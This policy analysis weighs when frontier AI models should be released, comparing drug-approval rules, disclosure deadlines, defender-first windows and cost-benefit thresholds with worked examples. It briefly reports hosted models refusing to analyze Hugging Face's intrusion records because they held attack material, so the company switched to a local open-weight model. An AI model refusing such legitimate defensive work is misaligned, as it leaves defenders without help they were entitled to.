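Some people have proposed that governments approve AI models much as the FDA approves drugs. AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* quotes a proposal by Markus Anderljung and colleagues that developers should need a license to deploy the most advanced models widely, and perhaps to develop them. It also lists opponents of an "FDA for algorithms", including Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, and then Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, concluded that simply copying the drug approval system would suit advanced AI badly. Their reasons also limit how far a developer can apply the calculations made for drugs to AI models.

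Drugs mostly harm the people who take them. A dying patient can reasonably accept a dangerous treatment, which is why the best threshold for pancreatic cancer is so loose. But when a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients never agreed to the risk. The harm also isn't limited by the number of users, because one attacker can injure thousands of people. Carpenter and Ezell note that risks from AI may spread from one place to another. The benefits can reach non-users too, so vaccines are a closer parallel than painkillers. A calculation that includes only users and producers, like the one for the user fees, would leave out many of the harms and benefits.

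Drug regulators also have a clearer question to answer. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* explains that they ask whether a drug works against an agreed end point, such as survival after five years. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses and no common end point. Montazerhodjat and Lo's calculations are therefore easier to apply to particular abilities than to a whole model. A developer could demand strong evidence of safety before letting everyone use a model for virology, and much less before letting them use it to edit letters. Carpenter and Ezell add that the product to be regulated is hard to define. For instance, a regulator might reasonably approve Fable 5 and refuse Mythos 5, although they differ only in their safeguards.

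A company that applies to the FDA has usually run trials with hundreds or thousands of patients, half of whom did not get the drug. An AI developer has test scores and reports from early customers, which do not show how much better off people are with the model. The AI Now Institute warns that a system can work well under controlled conditions and fail in real use. Its *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) recommends validating the benefits of AI as well as its risks, instead of relying on "breezy assertions that AI is inherently innovative". The institute generally favors tighter regulation, but critics who think a developer releases models too slowly should want the same evidence, because without it nobody can show that a delay did harm. This evidence should also be easier to collect than evidence about drugs, since a trial of a programming assistant can produce results in weeks, while a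 cancer trial may need years.

A patented drug may have no equal for a decade, while a substitute for an AI model can arrive within months. That limits the loss from a delay, but a model's short life also makes each month a larger share of its total value. Suppose a model would be worth $100 million a month more than the alternatives for 12 months, until a successor replaces it. If the developer releases it three months late and the successor still arrives on time, users lose $300 million, or a quarter of the total. With a 3% discount rate, the method that Philipson and colleagues used for drugs would show a loss of less than 1%, because it would move the whole year of use three months later, which is right only if the successor is three months late too.

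Harm from AI is also harder to count than harm from Vioxx. Kaiser Permanente's records showed which patients took the drug and which had heart attacks, so Graham could correct the voluntary reports. Records of AI use and records of harm are usually not linked. A developer may have records of what its users did, but banks, police forces and hospitals record the victims' losses, and they rarely know what tool the criminal used. The FBI's figures on AI-related fraud have the same weakness as the FDA's reports of side effects.

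The worst harms that people fear from AI have never happened. Carpenter and Ezell call this a problem of deep uncertainty, in which nobody can give reliable odds. Montazerhodjat and Lo could use records of past treatments to estimate the harm from side effects, but no records exist for a pandemic started with an AI model's help. Suppose a release would bring $1 billion in benefits and might contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm equals the benefits if the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. If well-informed people put that chance anywhere between one in 100,000 and one in 100, the expected harm is between $10 million and $10 billion, and the developer cannot tell from the calculation whether to release the model. Further testing might narrow that range, but users would go without the model while the tests ran.

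## Mathematical models of when to release

Calculations for drugs compare an approval with the same approval a year earlier or later. Computer security researchers have studied the narrower problem of how long to keep a software flaw secret while someone repairs it. In 2026, two papers adapted that work to find the best release date for an AI model. In both, the date depends mainly on whether defenders can use a head start before attackers catch up.

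### Deadlines for publishing software flaws

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program can publish it at once, or tell the program's maker and wait. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that sets a deadline for publication and a company that then decides when to release a patch. The paper shows that the company typically takes longer than is best for society, so the public body should shorten the deadline to speed it up. In some cases, the company then releases the patch on the day of the deadline.

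An invented example shows why the best deadline lies between immediate disclosure and permanent secrecy. Suppose attackers do $10,000 of damage a day while the flaw is secret, because a few have found it on their own, and $100,000 a day once it is public but unrepaired. The company pays for a tenth of the damage. Repairing the flaw in x days costs $36 million ÷ x, so faster repairs cost more. The company picks the repair date that minimizes its total cost.

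| Publication | Repair ready | Damage | Cost of repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Day 60 | $6 million | $0.6 million | $6.6 million |
| After 60 days | Day 60 | $0.6 million | $0.6 million | $1.2 million |
| Never | Day 190 | $1.9 million | $0.2 million | $2.1 million |

If nobody will ever publish the flaw, each day of delay costs the company only $1,000, and it takes 190 days to fix it. A 60-day deadline makes the company finish on time, because every day after that would cost it $10,000. Immediate publication puts the same pressure on the company, but users suffer ten times the damage while they wait for the fix.

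Arora, Telang and Xu also found that a longer deadline does not always lead to a better repair. If some users can protect themselves before the repair arrives, the best deadline is shorter, but those users can sometimes make everyone else worse off. Gated access to an AI model might have a similar effect if attackers switched from the approved organizations to less protected ones.

Security researchers now commonly give companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Oracle's Gambit* that this works only if attackers don't already know about the flaw, the company can repair it before they find it, and users can install the repair before attackers learn enough from it to exploit the flaw. AI models that speed up attackers make all three conditions less likely to hold. When a developer releases a new model, and to whom, then starts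 to matter as much as when a researcher publishes a flaw.

### Four policies and three groups

Commey considers a lab with a finished model that could help both attackers and defenders. The lab can keep access controlled, give selected defenders a head start before a public release (a defender-first window), or publish the weights immediately, with or without safeguards. The table shows the baseline values, in arbitrary units of welfare that Commey chose for illustration.

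| Policy | Benefits per year | Casual misuse per year | One-time irreversible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Defender-first window | 0.17, then 0.34 after release | 0.02, then 0.24 | 0.38, at release |
| Open weights with safeguards | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

Three groups respond to the lab's choice. Sophisticated adversaries, such as governments and organized criminals, can look for a substitute if the lab restricts the model. Opportunistic adversaries use a model only if it is easy to get, and they cause the casual misuse in the table. Defenders are many separate organizations and software maintainers. They can also look for a substitute but may lack the money or contacts to find one quickly.

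If substitutes arrive at random and sophisticated adversaries find them at a rate of s per year, the adversaries' chance of having one within t years is 1 − e^(−st), and their average wait is 1/s years. Commey sets s at 0.95, an average wait of just over a year, and the defenders' rate at 0.70, an average wait of about 17 months. When a group has several independent routes to a substitute, the rates add. For example, a route that takes two years on average (0.5 a year) and one that takes four (0.25 a year) together give a rate of 0.75, or an average wait of 16 months.

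The welfare from a policy is:

W = ∫ e^(−rt) [b(t) − h(t)] dt − I

The integral adds up the benefits b minus the harms h over all future time, discounted at rate r. I is the one-time irreversible loss. The harms h include casual misuse and the damage from the contest between sophisticated adversaries and defenders. That damage depends on how far the adversaries' capability exceeds the defenders', and a large gap does disproportionate harm. At the baseline values under controlled access, a year in which only the adversaries have the capability causes 1.24 units of harm, compared with 0.49 when both sides have it.

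For open weights with safeguards, the contest causes 0.36 units of damage a year, because more defenders can take part. Benefits of 0.34, minus 0.36 and the 0.24 from casual misuse, leave about −0.256 a year before rounding. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, that flow, continued forever, is worth −0.256 ÷ 0.35 = −0.73. Subtracting the irreversible loss of 0.38 gives −1.11. The same calculation gives −1.96 for minimally restricted weights, mainly because of the extra casual misuse. Because h includes damage that adversaries would do anyway, a policy that does more good than harm can still have a negative score, so only the differences between policies matter.

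Two of these choices affect the results considerably. A discount rate of 0.35 makes a benefit or harm three years away count for about a third of its value, whereas the drug studies used rates of 3% or 9%. The higher rate may suit models that soon become obsolete, but it is harder to justify for lasting harm. Commey also classes hosted and gated models together as controlled access. Fable 5, which anyone could buy, therefore falls under the same policy as Mythos 5, although many more people benefit from a model on general sale.

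### When restriction helps adversaries

Restricting a model gives sophisticated adversaries more time with the capability than defenders if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster. At the baseline rates, adversaries find one about four and a half months sooner on average, so a delay meant to give defenders time favors the attackers.

Immediate release increases defenders' access a little more than sophisticated adversaries' access, but this alone does not favor release. Without it, a defender has a 50% chance of having found a substitute a year after the decision, and a sophisticated adversary has a 61% chance. Immediate release raises both to 100%. It also gives the model to opportunistic adversaries, who had almost no other way to get it. If there are many of them, the harm they do can outweigh everything the defenders gain.

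The model may also be more useful for attack than for defense. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries as to defenders. After a year, release has added 0.68 units of capability for adversaries and 0.61 for defenders. Publishing the weights also causes the irreversible loss, which does not depend on who would have found a substitute first.

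The case for release is stronger if a sophisticated adversary already has a substitute, because restricting the model then does not limit that adversary. The lab should release the model with safeguards if the gains to defenders and other users exceed the harm from casual misuse and the irreversible loss. By Anthropic's account, the government's June 2026 order against Fable 5 was close to a case where a substitute already existed, since other models could find the same flaws.

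Restrictions can also hinder defenders who officially have access. In July 2026, when Hugging Face was investigating an intrusion into its systems, hosted models refused to analyze its records because the records contained real attack material. The company finished the analysis by running an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. Commey points out that nobody has measured how often this happens or how long it takes defenders to get an exception.

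### How useful a defender-first window is

A defender-first window protects people only if the selected defenders finish their work before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. A company that has the model but has not yet repaired its software is no safer. If m is the rate at which defenders turn access into working protection, and t is the length of the window in years, the probability that a representative defender finishes in time is:

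P = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m+s)t))

The first factor is the chance that the defender would finish before the adversary if there were no time limit. The second is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes. Commey's baseline for m is 2.5, so defenders take about five months on average. The table compares this with a case in which defenders take two years and adversaries three months.

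| Length of window | m = 2.5, s = 0.95 | m = 0.5, s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 6 months | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 1 year | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| No limit | 0.72 | 0.11 |

In the baseline case, a three-month window achieves more than half of what an unlimited window could, and extending the window beyond a year adds only two percentage points. In the other case, even an unlimited window would fail eight times out of nine. A lab could give exclusive access for a year there and protect almost nobody, while everyone else went without the model.

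Faster repairs can be better than a longer window. Doubling the baseline window from three months to six raises the probability from 0.42 to 0.60. Doubling the defenders' speed instead raises it to 0.65, without making other users wait longer. A lab could get more protection from paying for engineers to test and install repairs than from extending the delay. Commey recommends tying the window to milestones, such as tested repairs and protected systems.

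Nobody has measured m or s for any AI model, but there is some rough evidence. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's ability to find software flaws, used 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports on to software companies. The median time from report to repair was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Commey's m of 2.5 implies a median of 101 days, which is within that range. But a repair protects only the people who install it, so the true rate is probably lower.

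The nearest evidence for s comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports that the best open-weight models now match closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. If adversaries took five and a half months on average to catch up, s would be about 2.2. With m at 2.5, the probability of success would then be 0.37 for a three-month window and 0.53 for a year.

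Commey warns that the gap between release dates does not measure how long an adversary needs. A capable adversary might steal a model sooner, while others could not run an open one at all. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized chips for its open-weight model Kimi K3. AISI also cautions that its results do not show whether open models will soon match the latest jumps in hacking ability, including Claude Mythos Preview's.

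Commey's model assumes that each group finds substitutes independently, but anyone can download an open-weight model on the day it comes out. If such releases are the main source of substitutes, adversaries and well-equipped defenders will get them at about the same time, and adversaries will lose most of the advantage that restriction gives them. Smaller defenders might still take longer to put the new model to use.

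The first evidence from a real window comes from Project Glasswing. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese technology firms, and repaired reported flaws no more slowly than before. But the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change, so the study does not yet show that defenders fixed flaws before attackers could exploit them. Mosk also could not observe whether users had installed the repairs. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, but the study's estimates imply only roughly 470 extra disclosures a month, so many of the flaws may still have been unrepaired.

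### How often each policy wins

At the baseline values, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, which scores −1.067. Open weights with safeguards score −1.112, controlled access −1.459 and minimally restricted weights −1.955. Commey does not recommend a window that long, because it is close to the model's two-year limit.

The discount rate also makes such a long window look better. Postponing the irreversible loss by 1.72 years reduces its present value from 0.38 to about 0.21. This reduction of 0.17 units is almost four times the window's lead over immediate release with safeguards. If the loss counted equally whenever it occurred, the window would come second.

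Commey varied 13 inputs together to test how much the results depend on the baseline, and found the best policy for each of 2,048 combinations. Open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These figures depend on the ranges Commey chose, and nobody knows how likely each combination is, so they are not the probabilities that each policy is right.

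With narrower ranges, controlled access came out best in only 7.7% of cases, and minimally restricted weights in 0.5%. With wider ranges, controlled access came out best in 32.3% of cases, almost as often as open weights with safeguards (33.4%), and minimally restricted weights rose to 10.6%. Changing the ranges, with the same equations, can therefore make controlled access look like either a rare exception or one of the two leading policies.

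Controlled access came out best 25.3% of the time when adversaries were slowest to find substitutes and 12.9% when they were fastest. It came out best 2.5% of the time when casual misuse was lowest and 38.2% when it was highest. As the benefits of wider access rose from the lowest quarter of their range to the highest, its share fell from 31.5% to 6.5%. The model's value to its users therefore changed the outcome more than the adversaries' speed did, although arguments about withholding tend to focus on the adversaries.

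The 31.3% figure for the defender-first window also includes some very narrow wins. The window led by less than 0.01 units in 118 of its 642 wins. Some winning windows near such ties lasted only a few days, so they hardly differed from immediate release.

### A race between repair and attack

Landolt and colleagues model the release as a Stackelberg game, in which the lab commits to a decision first and a defender and an attacker respond to it. The lab can release the model to everyone, give it to the defender a number of weeks before the attacker gets it, or withhold it from both. The defender and attacker then compete over one to three software flaws for up to 48 weekly rounds. Landolt and colleagues solve the game backwards, starting with the best moves in the last round.

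The defender has to find a flaw, write a repair, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. The attacker has fewer steps. Each step has a fixed weekly chance of success, which depends on the AI model that side is using. If the chance is 0.25, the step takes four weeks on average. Adding up the average times for a single flaw, using the paper's success rates, shows how each release policy affects the race between the two sides.

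| Policy | Defender's model | Attacker's model | Repair released | Attack ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold from both | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Release to both | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Defender first | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model speeds up the repair by three weeks but the attack by more than four, so the attacker's lead grows from a week and a half to about three weeks. When only the defender has the better model, the repair comes out a week and a half before the attack is ready. Users still need time to install the repair, but fewer of them are exposed.

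In the full game, too, the gap in capability between attacker and defender matters much more than the level they share. When both sides move together from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the defender's welfare barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22, and attacks become about a quarter more frequent. When the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare rises to −9.47.

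Landolt and colleagues attribute the result to the defender's longer list of steps, but by their own estimates this seems to be only part of the explanation. With GPT-4o on both sides, the repair would take about 35 weeks and the attack about 39, so the defender would finish first despite having more to do. With newer models the attacker finishes first, because those models improve faster at attack than at repair. A future model especially good at testing repairs could reverse the order again.

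For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best policy when the software has two flaws is a defender-first window of 24 weeks, which raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 over immediate release. With one flaw, the best window is 12 weeks. Real software has far more than two flaws, but the calculation grows so quickly with the number of flaws that the researchers had to stop at three. They therefore describe the result as support for a defender-first release, not for a particular length of time.

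The researchers based the time users take to install patches on a report that software companies need about 63 days on average to fix known flaws. Five simulated experts, all played by GPT-5.1, estimated the chances of success from test results. When the researchers varied those chances within the range of the experts' answers, a defender-first window was best in 80% to 95% of trials, depending on which two models they compared. But five experts played by one AI model probably share its mistakes, so the range of their answers may understate the real uncertainty.

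The game also assumes that the attacker cannot find a substitute during the window. At Commey's baseline rate, a sophisticated adversary would have a 35% chance of getting one within 24 weeks. AISI's figures suggest a faster rate, which would raise the chance to about 64%. The game's single defender gets the model immediately and can see how far the attacker has progressed, whereas Project Glasswing had many separate defenders, none of whom had that information. Commey's model allows for incomplete coverage and for adversaries who find substitutes, so it gives a better idea of how a window can fail.

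### The cost of delay

Neither model measures what people lose during the wait. Commey assumes that a window subtracts 0.10 units a year, in addition to the lower benefits while access is limited. If the penalty were 0.13 instead, the 1.72-year window would score below immediate release with safeguards, though a shorter window might still score slightly above it. Commey varies this penalty too, but without evidence on which values are realistic. The paper's review of the evidence ends with six quantities to measure. They include the speed of adversaries and defenders and the harm from casual misuse, but not the benefits ordinary users forgo.

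Landolt and colleagues try costs from 0 to 0.5 per week and use 0.05 for their main result. They acknowledge that the cost "cannot be grounded in public data", and they chose 0.05 from the range in which the lab faces a real trade-off. At 0.05, a 24-week window has a total cost of 1.2 units and improves the defender's welfare by 3.48. Above about 0.145 per week, the same window would be worse than immediate release, and the lab should choose a shorter one or none.

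Landolt and colleagues also define the cost as what the lab loses by waiting. Ordinary customers do not appear in the game, so the model leaves out their lost consumer surplus unless the lab happens to lose the same amount. They suggest that a real lab might choose a window that is too short for society, because it cares more about its own costs than about the defender's welfare. If customers' losses are also counted, the lab's window could just as well be too long.

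Whether 0.05 is realistic depends on the dollar value of a unit. In the game, one unit is the damage from a week of attacks on a flaw that no user has repaired. The rough estimate for Mythos Preview, which assumed a 1% gain from general access, was that Americans lost about $33 million a week. That equals 0.05 units only if a week of such attacks does about $660 million of damage. If the attacks do $100 million of damage, the delay loses 0.33 units a week, and a 24-week window loses almost 8 units to gain 3.48.

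## How a release decision could count both sides

The mathematical models of release timing include a figure for the benefits lost to delay, with almost no evidence for it. A developer could estimate this loss instead, since it has the usage records and chooses the release date. But the rules developers follow rarely require such an estimate.

### What current rules require

Anthropic comes closest to requiring a comparison of risks and benefits. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report has to explain whether Anthropic believes the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits", but doesn't have to quantify those benefits. Anthropic must provide a separate analysis of benefits only when it thinks the industry as a whole poses a high risk and it defends its own models partly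 by pointing to the risk from other developers' models. The reports also cover all of Anthropic's current models together, so they don't have to consider whether a particular release should have come sooner or later.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic listed benefits such as discounts of 70 to 75% for nonprofits and research tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days. It tried to include only what it contributes beyond the rest of the industry, which is the right comparison, but it did not estimate what any of these benefits were worth. One short paragraph concludes that Anthropic's work to date passes "a societal cost-benefit test". Anthropic said this part of the report might need more detail if the risks rose. The brokerage Webull reports that Anthropic repeated the conclusion in August.

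Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives more figures. For example, security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws, and the World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. These figures are totals or comparisons with how people worked before, so they don't show what anyone would lose by using the next best model.

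*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes other developers' 2025 frameworks and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The table adds the main US state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| Rule | What the developer does | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Explains whether benefits justify the risks | Explanation required, but no estimate |
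| Meta | Assesses benefits alongside risks | Weighed, with no required figure |
| OpenAI | Adds safeguards when a model reaches set levels of ability | No estimate required |
| Google DeepMind | Argues that particular risks are low enough (a "safety case") | No estimate required |
| EU code of practice | Keeps risk within set limits, with a safety margin, and gives reasons for release | No estimate required |
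| California and New York laws | Publishes its safety measures and reports serious incidents | No estimate required |

A rule based only on risk treats a model that could speed up cancer research the same as an equally dangerous one that writes slightly better advertisements. That makes sense for a limit that nobody should exceed, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether a release stage should last one month or six.

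### Objections to cost-benefit analysis

Ziosi and colleagues discuss several ways of choosing between release and delay, and call cost-benefit analysis "poorly suited to safety-critical, high-uncertainty environments". Its inputs may be little more than guesses, and a single total doesn't show how uncertain they are. It also deals badly with public goods, such as trust in elections, which have no price because nobody buys them. Some harms, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, may not be the kind that a larger benefit elsewhere can make up for.

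These are good reasons not to let a formula make the decision, but weaker reasons to leave out the estimates. A developer that delays a model for three months has already judged that the protection is worth three months of lost use, and without figures nobody else can check that judgment. Even without knowing the exact chance of a disaster, the developer can calculate how high it would have to be to justify a delay, then ask whether the real chance is likely to be higher or lower. People who disagree about the odds can often still agree on whether the chance is above that threshold.

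One alternative is multi-criteria analysis, in which a panel scores each option on several scales, such as safety, privacy and usefulness, and then weights the scores. This lets the panel count harms that have no price. But the weights still determine how much usefulness the panel would give up for a little more privacy, so the panel makes the same trade-off less visibly.

Another method is robust decision making, which planners use for climate risks. They test each option against many possible futures and look for an option that does reasonably well in most of them. This method suits AI releases better, and it can use the same estimates of harm and benefit.

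Some industries begin with fixed limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of British nuclear plants, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between such limits, safety engineers commonly require operators to reduce the risk as far as is "reasonably practicable". To judge what is practicable, operators must compare the cost of a safety measure with the harm it would prevent, so even this approach includes some cost-benefit analysis. A similar rule for AI could forbid some risks outright and compare costs and benefits for the rest. That would be difficult because, for the worst harms, AI developers have nothing comparable to nuclear engineers' decades of experience with reactor failures.

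People who think developers are too cautious raise a different objection. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that restrictions on open models require confident evidence and that policymakers should weigh "proven risks" against the benefits. But if only proven risks counted, a developer would have to ignore a 2% chance of a very expensive flaw until the damage had happened. The same standard would exclude most of the benefits, because hardly anyone has measured what a single model adds beyond what its substitutes offer.

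### A table from drug regulation

Developers could adapt a format the FDA uses to review new drugs. Reviewers fill in a table with four rows: the disease, the treatments patients already have, the drug's benefits, and its risks along with ways to manage them. They record the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in the other. Most entries are in words, and reviewers can add calculations where the data support them.

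The row for existing treatments is especially useful because it makes substitutes hard to overlook. An AI developer would need a separate table for each of a model's important abilities. Each table would also need rows for people who gain or lose from the model without using it, and for changes that could happen during a delay, such as a rival's release.

Before filling in the table, the developer should list its options. The most promising are partial releases, such as approving some users first, blocking one ability, or hosting the model now and deciding about open weights later. The list should also include precautions that others can take. The commentary in AI Frontiers points out that banks can block suspicious payments and that companies selling synthetic DNA can control dangerous orders. If a developer could help them prepare within a month, a six-month delay would be hard to justify.

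### Estimating both sides for each group

Suppose a developer has finished a model and is considering a three-month stage in which only approved testers can use it. It estimates what everyone else would lose compared with the best tool they already have:

| Group without access | Number | Loss per member each month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 2 million | $2.50 | $5 million |
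| Programmers | 50,000 | $100 | $5 million |
| Laboratories and hospitals | 500 | $20,000 | $10 million |

The loss is $20 million a month, and half of it falls on 500 organizations. The developer could get such figures from timed tasks, or from how much payment existing users would accept to give up one model. Usage figures are a rougher guide. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's August report, treats the relatively low adoption of Fable 5 as a reason to hold such a model back. Low adoption suggests that the typical user would lose little, but it doesn't show how much a small group that depends on the model would lose.

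The developer should estimate harm the same way, asking which attackers would use the model, what they can already do without it, and who would suffer. In this example, a serious flaw would cause $10 billion more damage than would have happened anyway.

Some effects are too indirect to quantify. Anthropic acknowledged in its February report that its models may help other developers catch up, by letting them copy its methods or by attracting more investment to the industry. It could not tell whether faster progress would increase or reduce the overall risk. Delaying a release also has indirect effects, since waiting customers may go to a less careful competitor. The developer can describe such effects in words, give its best guess about their direction, and check whether they could plausibly reverse the decision.

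### When a three-month stage is worth it

Let p be the chance that the model has a serious flaw, q the share of such flaws the stage would catch in time, and H the damage from a flaw. The stage lasts m months, and users lose B in each. Staging is worth it if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the benefits it is certain to cost:

p × q × H > m × B

Suppose staging would catch half of all serious flaws. Staging costs 3 × $20 million, or $60 million, and catching a flaw prevents $10 billion of damage. Staging is then worthwhile if p, the probability of a serious flaw, is greater than $60 million ÷ (0.5 × $10 billion), which is 1.2%.

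Tests also raise false alarms. If the developer wrongly holds a tenth of sound models for another three months, the expected cost rises by almost $6 million and the threshold rises to about 1.3%. If repairing a real flaw also takes three months, the threshold is still about 1.3%, because real flaws are rare.

Other assumptions matter much more. The next table changes one at a time and leaves out false alarms.

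| Change | Staging is worthwhile above |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2% |
| The 500 laboratories and hospitals get the model at the start | 0.6% |
| The stage catches only one flaw in five | 3% |
| The damage beyond what attackers could do with other models is only $4 billion | 3% |
| Ten patients die for lack of the model, each death valued at $10 million | 3.2% |
| The developer can withdraw the model and limit the damage to $1 billion | 12% |

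Approving the laboratories and hospitals first halves the cost of the stage, provided the developer can trust them with the model. This makes staging attractive even when a flaw is quite unlikely. The ten deaths have the opposite effect, because they add $100 million to the cost, more than the value of all the ordinary use that the other 2 million people miss. The developer therefore has to list such permanent losses separately.

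The developer could reasonably doubt all of these numbers. If q might be anywhere from 20% to 80%, the threshold could be anywhere from 3% to 0.75%. If the damage might be anywhere from $1 billion to $50 billion, the threshold could be anywhere from 12% to 0.24%. Further work on this estimate should therefore focus on the size of the damage.

### Comparing more than two options

Staging may be better than immediate release and still not be the best choice. Suppose full access is worth $25 million a month, and approved testers get $5 million of that during the staged period. If the developer withholds the model from everyone and tests it in-house, users lose $75 million over three months and the tests catch only a fifth of flaws, because fewer people try the model in fewer ways.

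The developer could also release the model at once with its riskiest ability blocked, and release only that ability in stages. Suppose the block costs users $6 million a month, and the ability accounts for 80% of the chance of a flaw. Suppose also that staging would catch half of the flaws from that ability and none of the others. The next table shows the lost benefits plus the expected damage, in millions of dollars, for three possible probabilities of a flaw, assuming no false alarms.

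| Option | Benefits lost | Total at 0.1% | Total at 2% | Total at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 0 | 10 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Withhold and test in-house | 75 | 83 | 235 | 875 |
| Stage the whole model | 60 | 65 | 160 | 560 |
| Block and stage one ability | 18 | 24 | 138 | 618 |

Immediate release is best if a flaw is very unlikely, blocking one ability is best if the chance of a flaw is 2%, and staging the whole model is best if it is 10%. If nobody knows which column is right, the developer can compare how far each option could fall short of the best one. Immediate release could be $440 million worse than the best choice, while staging the whole model would be at most $55 million worse and blocking one ability at most $58 million worse. Full withholding costs more than either staging or blocking in every column, so the developer can reject it without knowing which column is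 right.

This kind of comparison, recommended in robust decision making, answers only part of the objection about uncertainty, because the result still depends on guesses about how well each option catches flaws.

### What waiting can teach

The value of information is how much a developer can expect its decision to improve if it waits to learn more. In the example, with a 2% chance of a flaw, the stage prevents an expected $100 million of damage and costs about $66 million, including false alarms, for a net gain of about $34 million. If the chance of a flaw is 1%, the stage produces a net loss of about $16 million.

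Information gained by delaying a release is useful only if it could change what the developer does. A developer that will release the model in three months whatever the testers find should release it now, unless defenders need the time. The same applies to a developer that waits without testing. Some flaws appear only when many people use a model, so private testing will not reveal them.

A stage that reveals no problems should make the developer more willing to release. Suppose the chance of a flaw was 2% before testing and the tests find nothing. Half of flawed models and nine tenths of sound ones would pass, so the chance falls to about 1.1%. This is below the 1.3% threshold, so the developer should now release the model, even though it was right to wait when the chance was 2%.

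If the chance was 5% at the start, it falls only to 2.8%, and a second stage is worthwhile if it would catch half of the remaining flaws. But flaws that survived three months of testing are probably harder to find. If the second stage would catch only a fifth of them, the threshold rises to 3.3%, which is above the 2.8% chance, so the developer should stop waiting.

The developer would do better to settle these rules before the stage starts, when nobody has a result to explain away. It would name an end date, the findings that would justify an extension, and the evidence that would allow an earlier release. For example, it might release the model after three months unless testers find a flaw above an agreed level of severity, or sooner if a rival releases an equivalent model. Every extension would need a new estimate of what the developer would learn from it.

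Anthropic's November 2026 delay has part of this structure. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company postponed training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. That gives the company a date for reconsidering, but "satisfied" is a vague criterion. The delay applies to pre-training, the first and largest stage of training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), so Anthropic is not withholding a working model, though its customers may still have to wait longer for one.

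### Publishing the forecast

The developer should publish its main estimates when it announces the decision, and later compare them with what happened. In the example, it would forecast a loss of $20 million a month with a range around it, a 2% chance of a serious flaw, and a date by which it expected a rival to offer a substitute. After the release, it could count how many people in each group switched to the model and ask them what they could now do that they couldn't before. It would also know whether the rival had offered a substitute by the forecast date.

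The 2% estimate is harder to check, because even 50 releases with the same estimate should produce only about one serious flaw. No developer releases that many comparable models in a short time, but several companies could pool their forecasts. They could also forecast more common events, such as smaller flaws, false alarms and successful bypasses of the safeguards. A company that is wrong about those by a factor of ten deserves less trust when it estimates rare ones.

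Some details would help attackers, such as which safeguard the developer considers weakest. The developer can give those details to outside reviewers first and publish them after fixing the problem. The estimates of lost benefits are rarely dangerous to publish, although a company may not want its competitors to see them.

### Catastrophic and irreversible harm

The rule p × q × H > m × B treats a 1% chance of losing $10 billion as equal to a certain loss of $100 million. That is reasonable for damage that a society can repair and insure against, but much less convincing for a disaster from which it may not recover.

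With a possible loss of $1 trillion and the other numbers unchanged, staging becomes worthwhile at a chance of just 0.012%, or about one in 8,300. No test of an AI model can distinguish that from one in 80,000. A developer who followed the calculation would delay nearly every powerful model, and would usually delay again after a stage that revealed no problems. The developer shouldn't treat the result as settling the decision. It could instead set a limit on the risk of catastrophe, require a strong argument that the model is within that limit, and compare costs and benefits only to choose among the options that meet it.

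Anthropic's policy contains a rule of this type. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it commits to delaying development and release until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. Benefits to users don't affect this commitment, but it ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, because Anthropic thinks a developer that stops alone may let companies with weaker protections set the pace. The limit therefore depends on what rivals do, which is understandable for a single company but would be a strange way for a government to set a safety standard.

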